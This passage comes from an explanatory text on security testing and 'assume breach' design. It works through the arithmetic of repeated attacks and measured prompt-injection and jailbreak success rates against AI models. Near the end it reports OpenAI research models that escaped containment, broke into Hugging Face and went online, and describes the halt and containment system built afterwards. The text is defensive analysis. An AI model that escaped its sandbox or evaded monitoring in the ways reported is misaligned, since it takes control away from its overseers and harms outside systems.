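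Shi and colleagues collected 1,630 Firefox flaws over nine years, or about 180 a year. At that rate, one evaluation of one model produced about a year and a half's worth. The comparison is rough because the two counts may define a flaw differently.

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, with almost no human guidance, found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which must have entered the code in about 1999, early in the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Developers with an unusually strong interest in security then missed it for two more decades.

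A falling rate of discovery can therefore mean that one search method has stopped finding flaws, while many remain for the next method to find. In the formula, d depends on the search method as well as the flaw, so it jumps when a better method arrives. A good time to repeat a test is when attackers' tools improve, even if the system has not changed.

Better tools also shorten the time an owner can afford to wait. Suppose the owner takes an average of D days to find and repair a flaw, attackers take an average of A days to find it, and both have a constant chance of success each day. The probability that the attackers get there first is:

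D / (A + D)

If D is 135 days and A is 1,000 days, that probability is about 12%. If AI cuts A to 100 days, it rises to 57%. To get back to 12%, the owner would have to cut D by the same factor of ten, to about 13 or 14 days.

Defenders have some advantages, since they can give a model the source code, run it before release and repair what it finds before an attacker sees the product. Continuous searching with strong models might also reduce the supply of flaws much faster than people ever did. The 2026 results are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because they come from the start of the process. If later searches with equally good or better models find far fewer flaws in the same code, the case that searching depletes the supply of flaws will be much stronger than it was in 2006.

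### Cost, familiarity and unrepaired findings

Cost is the simplest objection. Suppose a thorough test costs the building-supplies firm $40,000, two serious flaws appear each year, and each flaw costs an expected $10,000 for every year it stays open. Testing twice a year instead of once cuts the average time a flaw stays open from 548 days to 274. That saves three quarters of a year per flaw, or $15,000 a year, which is less than the $40,000 cost of the extra test. Doubling the frequency again would cost another $80,000 a year and save only another $7,500.

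A bank with losses 20 times as large would save $300,000 from the second test and should buy it. The small firm would do better with nightly replay, a short test after each important change and a thorough exercise every year or two. The firm can reasonably stop testing a canteen menu that nobody has changed since 2019. A system that handles money needs some testing until its owner shuts it down, then a final check that the old mailbox and bank link no longer work.

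Familiarity both helps and harms a standing team. Clark and colleagues' results suggest that people who know a system find its flaws faster. But a permanent team gets to know the developers and may depend on them for its budget, which makes it harder to keep the independence that the Defense Science Board wanted. The team may also stop noticing some problems. A tester who has spent three years watching managers approve payments without reading them may no longer see this as a flaw.

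Organisations can keep the knowledge and limit the harm by adding outsiders. EU financial rules require firms that use their own staff for threat-led tests to hire external testers for every third test. The Navy had its outside network. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced a similar arrangement for its long-established AI red team. The company has funded 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists in particular attacks, languages and regions who can join its exercises.

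The specialists address the problem of familiarity more directly. Microsoft's gifts to the laboratories carry no conditions, which protects the researchers' independence but also leaves them free not to attack Microsoft's products. A laboratory that hopes for another gift may still hesitate to embarrass Microsoft.

Another weakness of automated replay is that developers can tune a system to the test. If they train the assistant's model on the 500 attacks in the nightly run, it may learn to refuse those attacks and little else. The firm can check for this by keeping 100 of the attacks secret from the developers. If the success rate falls from 20% to 1% on the 400 known attacks but only from 20% to 15% on the secret ones, most of the apparent improvement comes from the model learning the known attacks.

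The same problem could affect a wider effort to standardise AI testing. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes an agreement under which the company and US government testers will develop shared data sets and more reproducible methods for adversarial testing. Shared tests make it much easier to compare products and check repairs. They also let every developer prepare for the same attacks, so the testers will need a supply of new, unpublished ones.

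The most serious objection today is that testers can find flaws faster than anyone can repair them. In April 2026 Penligent, a security company, relayed Anthropic's figure that more than 99% of Mythos Preview's findings were still undisclosed because nobody had repaired them yet. That figure dates from shortly after the search, so the share should have fallen since. If testers report 20 flaws a month and the developers repair ten, 120 are waiting after a year, and a new report at the back of the queue waits another 12 months. Testing more often then only makes the queue longer.

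Those 120 flaws would exist even if the firm didn't know about them, and attackers with similar tools may find them too. Once the owner knows about a flaw, they can also take steps short of a full repair, such as switching off a feature or watching for anyone who tries to exploit it. But the money for the next test might do more good if spent on a programmer to repair flaws. With monthly tests and a repair time of 90 days, a flaw at the firm stays open for an average of 225 days. Weekly tests of the same quality would cut this to about 122 days if each test were independent of the others, which is unlikely. Keeping the tests monthly but cutting the repair time to ten days would reduce the average to 145 days, and this reduction wouldn't depend on extra tests finding anything new.

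The firm could make it a rule that when more than ten serious findings are waiting to be fixed, the testers stop looking for new ones and help the developers with repairs. The nightly replay would keep running, because it takes almost no effort and shows whether the repairs still work.

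## Why a determined attacker should be expected to succeed

A firm that tests every month and repairs each finding within ten days will still have unrepaired flaws on any given day. Many security practitioners therefore assume that a determined attacker will get in sooner or later. A determined attacker wants this particular target, can afford to fail many times and tries something different after a failure. The argument has four premises:

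1. The defender has to protect every path to the attacker's goal.
2. The attacker needs only one path that works.
3. Attempts are cheap, so the attacker can make many of them.
4. Attackers adapt, so a defence that stopped the last attempt may not stop the next one.

Each premise has exceptions, and some of them are large enough to change the conclusion for a particular system.

### One path against all of them

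Suppose the building-supplies firm knows of 50 ways an attacker could get a false payment, and has a 99% chance of having blocked each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that it has blocked all 50 is 0.99^50, or about 60%. The firm therefore has about a 40% chance of having left at least one open, and there may be other ways it doesn't know about.

The first premise is weaker when many attack paths pass through the same point. For example, both paths in the invoice assistant's attack tree passed through the payment check. If the firm made that check reliable, attackers would concentrate on it, but the firm would have much less to defend.

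Some defences do block a particular method of attack. A 128-bit secret key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker making a billion billion guesses a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Attackers usually look for a way to avoid guessing the key, as they could with Sequoia's voting machines, which stored their keys in the software.

The usual reply to the second premise is that once inside, an attacker has to avoid detection at every step, while the defender only needs to notice one. If a theft takes ten steps and the defender has a 10% chance of noticing each, the attacker goes unnoticed about 35% of the time (0.9^10). If the chance of noticing each step is 20%, that falls to about 11%.

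This is a good reply for long attacks, such as a break-in that moves from one computer to another over weeks, but a poor one for a false payment, which may take a single email and a few seconds. It also depends on somebody paying attention, and the operators in GAO's weapons tests ignored the reboot that the testers caused.

### How repeated attempts add up

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, the probability that k of them all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

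1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |

A fraudster who can send 500 false invoices to an assistant that rejects 99 out of 100 will almost certainly get at least one paid, even though the assistant may well be more careful than a tired clerk.

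The formula assumes that failing has no consequences for the attacker. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on its tests of that model, Anthropic objects that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

To include detection, let c be the probability that the firm notices a failed attempt and shuts the attacker out for good. Each attempt then ends the contest in the attacker's favour with probability p, or in the firm's favour with probability (1 − p) × c. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The probability that the attacker eventually wins is:

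p / (p + (1 − p) × c)

With p at 1% and c at 10%, the chance of eventual success is only about 9%, however patient the attacker is. Without detection, success would be almost certain. The risk of detection is the most serious objection to the argument, and it applies to any attacker who can't easily start again. A dishonest supplier, for example, has only one approved account and loses a real customer if the firm catches him.

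If the firm treats each email address as a new person, a stranger who uses ten addresses raises his chance of winning at least once from 9% to about 61% (1 − 0.91^10).

Attackers can also practise on a copy of the target, where the defender won't see their failed attempts. The Multics team debugged its programs on a duplicate machine. A fraudster could similarly rent the same language model as the firm, build a rough copy of its assistant and make 500 attempts on that. The firm would see only the invoice that worked. How well the results carry over depends on how closely the copy matches the firm's software, which the fraudster may have to guess.

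### What a test with no successes allows

Suppose the firm's testers send 300 false invoices and the assistant pays none of them. It is tempting to conclude that the success rate is zero, but a low rate would often produce the same result. With a true rate of p, the probability of no successes in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

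(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p. So:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 tests without a success, the statisticians' rule of three puts the upper limit on the true success rate at about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were above 1%, fewer than one in 20 such sets of tests would produce no successes. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But at 1%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would almost always succeed at least once. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 tests without a success.

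The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as an agent operating a web browser, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. This is a very good result, but by the rule of three, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable.

The limit also applies only to the kind of attack and setting tested. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to plant instructions in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

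The attacks may also be out of date. Anthropic ran the browser tests in its Fable 5.1 card with attacks that testers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Even if all of these had failed, the rule of three would have given an upper bound only on the success rate of old attacks, not on that of someone working on the new model.

### Attempts that resemble each other

Repeated attacks, like repeated tests, are rarely independent, because an attack that has failed once will usually fail again. Later attempts therefore raise the overall chance of success by less than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

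Suppose 2% of firms have an assistant that pays half of all false invoices, and the other 98% have one that never pays any. A single invoice to a randomly chosen firm still succeeds 1% of the time, as in the earlier example. But if an attacker sends 100 invoices to the same firm, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 2%, instead of 63%, because repeated attempts don't help against an assistant that never pays false invoices.

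Published results for AI models fall between these two cases. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Gray Swan's attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula for independent attempts gives 38% for ten, which is close to the measured rate, and 99% for 100, which is far too high. Still, a buyer who saw only the 4.7% figure would badly underestimate a patient attacker.

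The Fable 5.1 card shows the same pattern more clearly. Gray Swan built an automated attacker that hides instructions in material a model reads while writing software. The attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 tasks. With an extra filter for planted instructions switched on, 2.05% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same 2.05% chance, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 39 of the 40 tasks, but it did so in only 18. It failed all 200 attempts at each of the other 22, so more attempts of the same kind would probably have achieved little there.

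### Attackers that learn

An attacker's chance of success grows faster with repeated attempts if he learns from his failures. Suppose a fraudster's first fake invoice has a 0.1% chance of being paid, his second 0.2%, his third 0.3% and so on, because he studies each refusal. After 50 attempts, he has about a 73% chance of having succeeded at least once, compared with about 5% if the chance had stayed at 0.1% per invoice.

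Gray Swan also trained a stronger version of its attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Claude Opus 5 without the extra filter, the share of successful attempts rose more than 30-fold, from 2.68% to 90.93%, and the number of tasks with at least one success rose from 27 to all 40. The model, the tasks and the number of attempts were the same, so the difference came from the attacker. The first success rate therefore depended on the attacker's strength as well as on Opus 5.

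Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 tasks it later attacked. A real attacker usually knows the target in less detail, which is a fair reason not to expect a 91% success rate outside the laboratory. This is less reassuring for the building-supplies firm, because its suppliers already know what its invoices look like and roughly how it handles them.

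The results for Fable 5.1 also support the first premise, about covering every path. When a filter flags a request as possibly related to computer crime or biological weapons, Anthropic's software sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack went through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter was meant to prevent one kind of misuse, but it gave a different kind of attacker an easier target. The comparison may make Fable 5.1 look more secure than it is, because the filter decided which requests it answered.

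Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published language-model defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically used a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose attack program not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adjusted their attacks to each defence, used plenty of computing power, and also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. Their success rate was above 90% against most of the 12 defences.

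Two of the defences make the user's task more prominent to the model, so that planted text is less likely to distract it. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them. An automated search that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time, and the human contestants found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other. Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand, so errors by an automated judge can't explain the gap.

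The study is strong evidence that a fixed list of attacks is a poor test of a defence. It is weaker evidence about working products, because Nasr and colleagues examined each defence on its own, while companies usually combine several. They also tested whether each defence could fail, and deliberately did not measure how much effort that took. Their standard comes from cryptography, where a defence counts as sound only if no realistic amount of computing could break it. They argue that a defence does not meet that standard if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it within a day. This is a reasonable standard for a claim that a defence is robust, but a small firm might be quite content with a defence that takes a day to break.

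### A public contest

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, held in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 AI models working as agents in 44 simulated settings, such as customer support or finance. They tried to make the agents break their own rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records.

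The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or roughly 3.4%. Every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour. Attacks that contestants typed directly to the agent succeeded 5.7% of the time on average, compared with 27.1% for attacks hidden in material that the agent read, which is the kind that threatens an assistant that reads invoices.

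The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one attempt, the attacks produced between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten, the figure was close to 100% for most models. These attacks had already succeeded at least once, so the result applies to an attacker with a good collection, not a beginner. But such collections are easy to share, and attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to beat the weaker ones, so a fraudster could develop attacks on one model and use them against another.

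The contest also favoured attackers because they got immediate feedback and nobody reported failed attempts to the police, which made c zero in the detection formula. Developers have also improved their models a great deal since the contest, which took place in spring 2025.

### What has improved

The clearest measure of progress before 2026 is how long an expert needs to jailbreak a model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that for some models this time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, where Davies works. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government announcement, gives a similar figure, a roughly 40-fold increase between model generations for "universal" jailbreaks, which get around a model's rules in general instead of for a single question. The institute's testers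 still found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined.

If an expert's time costs $150 an hour, the cost of a jailbreak rose from $25 to about $1,050. That would discourage a curious teenager, but a criminal group or an intelligence service could easily afford it.

The gains were also uneven. Davies reports that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes. He attributes the improvement to companies' engineering work on safeguards, since a model's general ability had very little to do with how well it resisted jailbreaks. Developers therefore can't expect the problem to disappear as models become more capable, but they can make attacks much harder where they focus their effort.

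The 2026 system cards show further progress against planted instructions. The table gives the results Anthropic published with Fable 5.1 from a Gray Swan test that used attacks collected from public contests.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

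With ten attempts, attackers were one-seventh as likely to succeed against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every test of this kind.

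These rates depend on how new the attacks are. Opus 5's rate with 15 attempts was 2.0% when The Decoder reported on it, and 4.8% in the later test shown in the table. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later test added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and had Anthropic's other filters switched on. Anthropic found that those filters did not make the models easier to attack in this test, so the new material is the most likely explanation for the increase. Even Fable 5.1's 1.0% comes from replaying existing attacks, while the trained attacker found a successful attack in most of the coding tasks.

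### The falling price of an attempt

An attacker who succeeds with probability p needs an average of 1/p attempts, so if each attempt costs a, a success costs an average of a/p. Suppose a convincing false invoice costs a fraudster $5 to prepare and 1% of them work. Each success then costs him $500 on average and earns up to $4,900. If software cuts the cost of an invoice to five cents, he can make the same profit per success when 0.01% of them work. The firm would have to make its assistant 100 times harder to fool to keep the fraud as expensive as before.

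Attack attempts have recently become cheaper. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, published a warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers were faster and more persistent, worked on a larger scale and spent less. They combined cheap AI models with attack software originally designed for red teaming.

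This supports the third premise, but it is weak evidence that determined attackers always win. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools did nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do. It said that organisations that neglect basic security now have less room for error. Many of these attackers probably don't care which organisation they break into and will move on from one that has installed its updates.

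Defenders also benefit when flaws are easier to find. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), NCSC head Richard Horne warns that attackers can now exploit old flaws on a huge scale, but adds that AI lets people find and repair them faster than ever. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, repaired more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

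### Some attack, this attack and any defence

The claim that some attack will succeed applies to a long series of attempts with different methods, not to any single attempt. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who sends 500 invoices should expect at least one to work, even though any given invoice will probably fail.

Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 after extensive red teaming. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it shortly after the launch, and that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. A jailbreak technique later led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reports that the model returned with a new filter that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases.

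That is strong protection against this attack, but it is little evidence of protection against the next one, which will probably be different because attackers know about the filter. Even for the blocked technique, a success rate just under 1% would give someone with 100 independent attempts up to a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it temporarily set Claude Opus 5.5's filters to allow a wider safety margin even though it found no critical jailbreak in that model.

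People also confuse an attacker's chance of succeeding against someone with his chance of succeeding against a particular target. A criminal who sends one false invoice to each of 1,000 firms, with a 1% chance of success at each, will almost certainly defraud at least one and should expect about ten payments. Yet each firm has a 99% chance of escaping. A particular firm should expect to be defrauded only if the criminal has a reason to keep targeting it.

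Defence is still useful. If the building-supplies firm cuts the success rate of a false invoice from 10% to 0.1%, an attacker needs 693 attempts instead of seven for an even chance of success. The extra attempts give the firm many more opportunities to notice him. If it catches and permanently excludes an attacker after 10% of failed attempts, the same cut reduces his chance of ever succeeding from 53% to 1%. Improving both prevention and detection therefore helps much more than improving either alone, and the firm can use the extra time to limit what a successful false invoice could cost.

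## Designing for an attack that succeeds

If some attack will eventually succeed, the owner of a system should decide in advance how much damage it can do. Security engineers call this approach "assume breach". They design a system as if an attacker were already inside it, so that the damage stays small, somebody notices it and the owner can repair it.

### From the NSA to NIST

The best-known statement of the idea came from Debora Plunkett, then head of the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, which protected national security networks. According to eWeek, she argued at a forum on December 16, 2010, that the agency had to design its systems with the expectation that attackers would get inside. Fox News reported that she expected the most sophisticated intruders to go unnoticed and wanted the agency to assume that no component was safe. WikiLeaks had just begun publishing 250,000 American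 diplomatic cables. Their source, the army private Chelsea Manning, had legitimate access to the network, so stronger barriers against outsiders would not have prevented the leak.

The next day, Rash (2010) commented in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step* that this was hardly news, because good security has several layers and allows for breaches. The idea dates back at least to 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who had both worked on Multics, set out the principle of least privilege. Under this principle, each program and each user should have only the permissions the job requires. An attacker who takes over such a program can do little with it. Plunkett's remarks mattered mainly because she was responsible for some of the country's most secret networks and admitted publicly that her agency could not keep everyone out.

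The NSA's *Operating on a Compromised Network* (2014) is a checklist for people who must keep working on a network that an intruder has already entered, with each measure rated by importance.

In a 2014 white paper on its cloud services, Microsoft described moving from only trying to prevent breaches to assuming that they happen, and it built this assumption into its red teaming. Its red team attacked the live services, but not customers' data, and a blue team tried to detect and remove the attackers. Microsoft measured how long the red team took to get in and gain wider permissions, and how long the blue team took to notice and recover.

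NIST's Special Publication 800-207 (2020) describes "zero trust", in which a user or program is not trusted merely for being on the company's network. The system checks each request for access, on the assumption that an attacker is already present. Special Publication 800-160, volume 2 (revised in 2021), covers what happens when such checks fail. It lists 14 techniques for building systems that can anticipate attacks, withstand them, recover and adapt. One is "non-persistence", which means regularly discarding and replacing parts of a system. If the building-supplies firm rebuilt the invoice assistant's computer from a clean copy every night, an intruder who got in on Monday would have to break in again on Tuesday.

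### Testing the parts from inside

In an ordinary penetration test, the testers may spend most of a three-week test getting in and have two days left to see what they can reach. In an assumed-breach test, the firm gives the testers a clerk's password or control of a copy of the assistant on the first morning, and they spend the test trying to do as much damage as the rules allow.

| Part of the design | At the building-supplies firm | How the testers check it from inside |
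|---|---|---|
| Limited privileges | The assistant can pay approved suppliers but cannot add new ones | They use the assistant's own password to try to add a supplier or raise the approval limit |
| Separation | The assistant's computer has no connection to payroll, and it can read the delivery records but not change them | They look for any route from that computer to the other systems |
| Detection | An unusual run of payments sends an alert to a manager's phone | They order odd payments from a dummy account and note when anyone reacts |
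| A tested way to stop | Any manager can cancel the assistant's access at the bank | They start a run of dummy payments, ask a manager to stop it and time the result |
| Recovery | The firm keeps backups that the assistant cannot alter | They corrupt a copy of the supplier list and ask the staff to restore it |
| Ready substitute | Clerks can still pay bills by hand | They switch the assistant off for a day and count the bills that go out late |

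A strong safeguard can make up for a weak one. Suppose a hijacked assistant pays a thief $4,900 every ten minutes. Over a 60-hour weekend in which nobody reads the alerts, the firm loses about $1.76 million. But if the assistant pays small bills from its own account, which never holds more than $50,000, the account runs out after ten payments, in under two hours. The limit on privileges keeps the loss to $49,000 even though detection has failed.

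The manager must be able to stop the assistant without relying on its cooperation. Telling it to stop won't work if the thief's hidden text has told it to ignore such messages, so the manager should be able to cut off its access at the bank.

Recovery is hard because the firm has to know how far back the damage goes. If the Pentagon had restored its Multics software from a copy that Honeywell had supplied, it would have restored the trap door too. Repairs can also cause damage. The NSA's checklist recommends considering more frequent password changes on a compromised network, but warns that uncoordinated changes to the passwords that applications use may lock users out.

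The substitute is probably the easiest part to lose by accident, because a manual procedure is useless once the clerks who know it have left.

An assumed-breach test doesn't show how hard it is to get in, so the firm would still need an ordinary test from outside to estimate that.

### What limiting the damage is worth

Suppose a thief has a 30% chance each year of taking over the assistant and stealing $1,000,000. On average this costs the firm 0.3 × $1,000,000 = $300,000 a year. The firm can reduce the chance of a theft, the size of the loss, or both.

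| Change | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Halve the chance | 15% | $1,000,000 | $150,000 |
| Cap the loss | 30% | $50,000 | $15,000 |
| Both | 15% | $50,000 | $7,500 |

The cap lowers the average cost much more than halving the chance does, because it cuts the loss by a factor of 20. This advantage depends on the numbers, since prevention that cut the chance to 1.5% would also bring the average cost down to $15,000.

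The two options would still differ in the worst case. If a loss of $1,000,000 would bankrupt the firm, better prevention leaves a small chance of bankruptcy every year, but a working cap removes that risk. That firm should value the cap more than it would if it compared only the averages.

The cap has to work, though. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it fails when the firm needs it, perhaps because someone gave the assistant access to the main account during a busy month and forgot to remove it. The average cost is then:

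0.3 × (0.9 × $50,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000) = $43,500

This is nearly three times the cost with a reliable cap, so a test that finds and removes the forgotten access is worth up to $28,500 a year. The cap must also limit the total theft. If a clerk refills the account every morning without checking the payments, the loss is capped only at $50,000 a day, and the thief can take the full million in 20 days.

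### Planning to replace a code

Cryptographers have planned for the failure of methods they believe to be sound. A large quantum computer could break the methods that most computers have used to agree on secret keys, so in 2016 NIST started a competition to find replacements. In July 2022 it chose a method called Kyber and kept studying four others as possible alternatives, including SIKE, which had unusually small keys.

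Less than a month later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, mathematicians at KU Leuven, published an attack that recovered a SIKE key in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a 1997 theorem about the kind of curves SIKE relied on. Cryptographers had been studying SIKE's underlying method since 2011. The flaw was in the mathematics, so changing the code could not have fixed it. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure.

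The attack did little practical harm because nobody yet depended on SIKE. Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, had tried it on real connections in 2019, but paired it with a conventional method. Someone who recorded those connections and later broke SIKE would still have had to break the other method.

NIST published its standard based on Kyber, now called ML-KEM, in 2024. In March 2025 it chose another of the four candidates, HQC, as a backup. ML-KEM relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while HQC relies on error-correcting codes, which engineers also use to repair garbled messages. A mathematical discovery that broke ML-KEM would therefore probably leave HQC intact, whereas it might also break a backup based on lattices.

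HQC needs more computing resources than ML-KEM, and NIST still recommends ML-KEM for general use. When NIST chose HQC as a backup, it expected to finish the standard in 2027. Even a finished standard helps only owners who can install HQC. A bank can replace ML-KEM in its web software with an update, but a manufacturer that has built ML-KEM into a chip may have to replace the chip.

Replacing an encryption method also protects only future messages. An attacker who has stored years of encrypted traffic can read it once the old method fails.

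### AI flaws with no known patch

Programmers often fix an ordinary security flaw by changing a few lines of code, but Sinha and colleagues write that many of the best-known flaws in AI systems have no known fix. They give the example of pictures altered slightly so that an image classifier misidentifies what they show. By 2025, researchers had studied these "adversarial examples" for more than a decade and made little progress in preventing them. Similarly, developers can train a language model to resist hidden instructions, but they can't prove that no other wording would work.

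Older technologies have flaws like this too. Spectre is a family of attacks on modern processors, which save time by guessing the next instructions and can leak data in the process. Preventing it completely would mean giving up much of that speed. The Border Gateway Protocol, which network operators use to announce the internet addresses they can reach, was designed with no way to check the announcements, and it is too entrenched to replace. Sinha and colleagues write that in both cases engineers block known attacks, add safeguards that make attacks harder to carry out, and rely on several layers of defence.

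They recommend the same for AI, and want red teams to report this kind of flaw as a class, with each working attack as a separate finding. The building-supplies firm's developers could close the finding about white text, but the entry for prompt injection would stay open as long as the firm used the assistant.

Sinha and colleagues also want designs that do not need the AI model to be perfectly secure. For example, the firm could have the model read invoices but give it no tools. The model could only fill in a form with the supplier's number, the order number and the amount, and an ordinary program would check the form against the delivery records and send the payment. Hidden text could still make the model enter a wrong amount, but not add a supplier or use the bank link. This assistant would be less flexible, because it couldn't deal with a supplier who writes to suggest payment in two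 instalments.

In 2025, Sinha and colleagues thought that people still had a rare chance to standardise secure designs before insecure ones became established. That chance shrinks each time another firm connects a model directly to its bank.

### OpenAI's containment and halt system

An AI company has to plan for a model that causes the breach itself. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, a research model at OpenAI got around the controls that kept it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the route. OpenAI had separated its agents from one another but left them all connected to an internal service that supplied software components. The model wrote files to that service, which the agents used as a message board, and the same service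 gave them a way onto the internet.

In the next failure, OpenAI's detection worked reasonably well, but its automatic stop failed. On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and somebody ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

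TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and decided to start a fresh run rather than resume training the model involved.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the revised design, which combines four kinds of protection: training models to behave as their developers intend, restricting what they can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI accepts that it cannot yet rely on training alone, so during research it depends mostly on containment and monitoring. Models in training have no internet connection and work in a restricted environment inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer). Another barrier surrounds the whole group of computers.

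OpenAI red teams these barriers from inside by having teams of its strongest models try to escape the restricted environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. The same kinds of failure occurred in July and September, but this time the company was looking for them. The attacking models come from the same company as the models the barriers are meant to contain and may have similar blind spots, so a test that found no way out would be more convincing if outsiders had also tried to find one.

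To be able to stop its research models, OpenAI built a central system that connects all the work they do. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system breaks down. The system acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgets to build a stop button into an experiment.

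The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop the agent. In September, most of the two and a half hours passed after a person had acknowledged the alert. If that person had given the order at once and the new system had worked, the agent would have been online for about 16 minutes. If staff had spent an hour discussing what the alert meant, the new system would have made little difference to the total. Drills should therefore include the discussion and time the whole sequence, from the model's first forbidden action to its last.

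Stan reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order on September 18 telling state officials to advance a "kill switch" for the most capable AI models and to check regularly that it works. Experts doubt that a switch would be enough, because large models run in data centres around the world designed to keep working when parts fail, and one company may not control them all.

### Switching off under pressure

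In October 2026, the owners of a large part of the web had to decide quickly whether to take their sites offline. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites, could let a stranger take control of a server. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts how a team at the security firm Calif used AI to develop working attacks on the flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, and told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The foundation spent months getting fixes to the biggest web hosts before releasing them publicly on October 21.

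Smaller operators learned of the flaws and the fixes at about the same time as the criminals did. Many took their sites offline while they prepared the update (Popular AI, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, and some Japanese banks took services offline.

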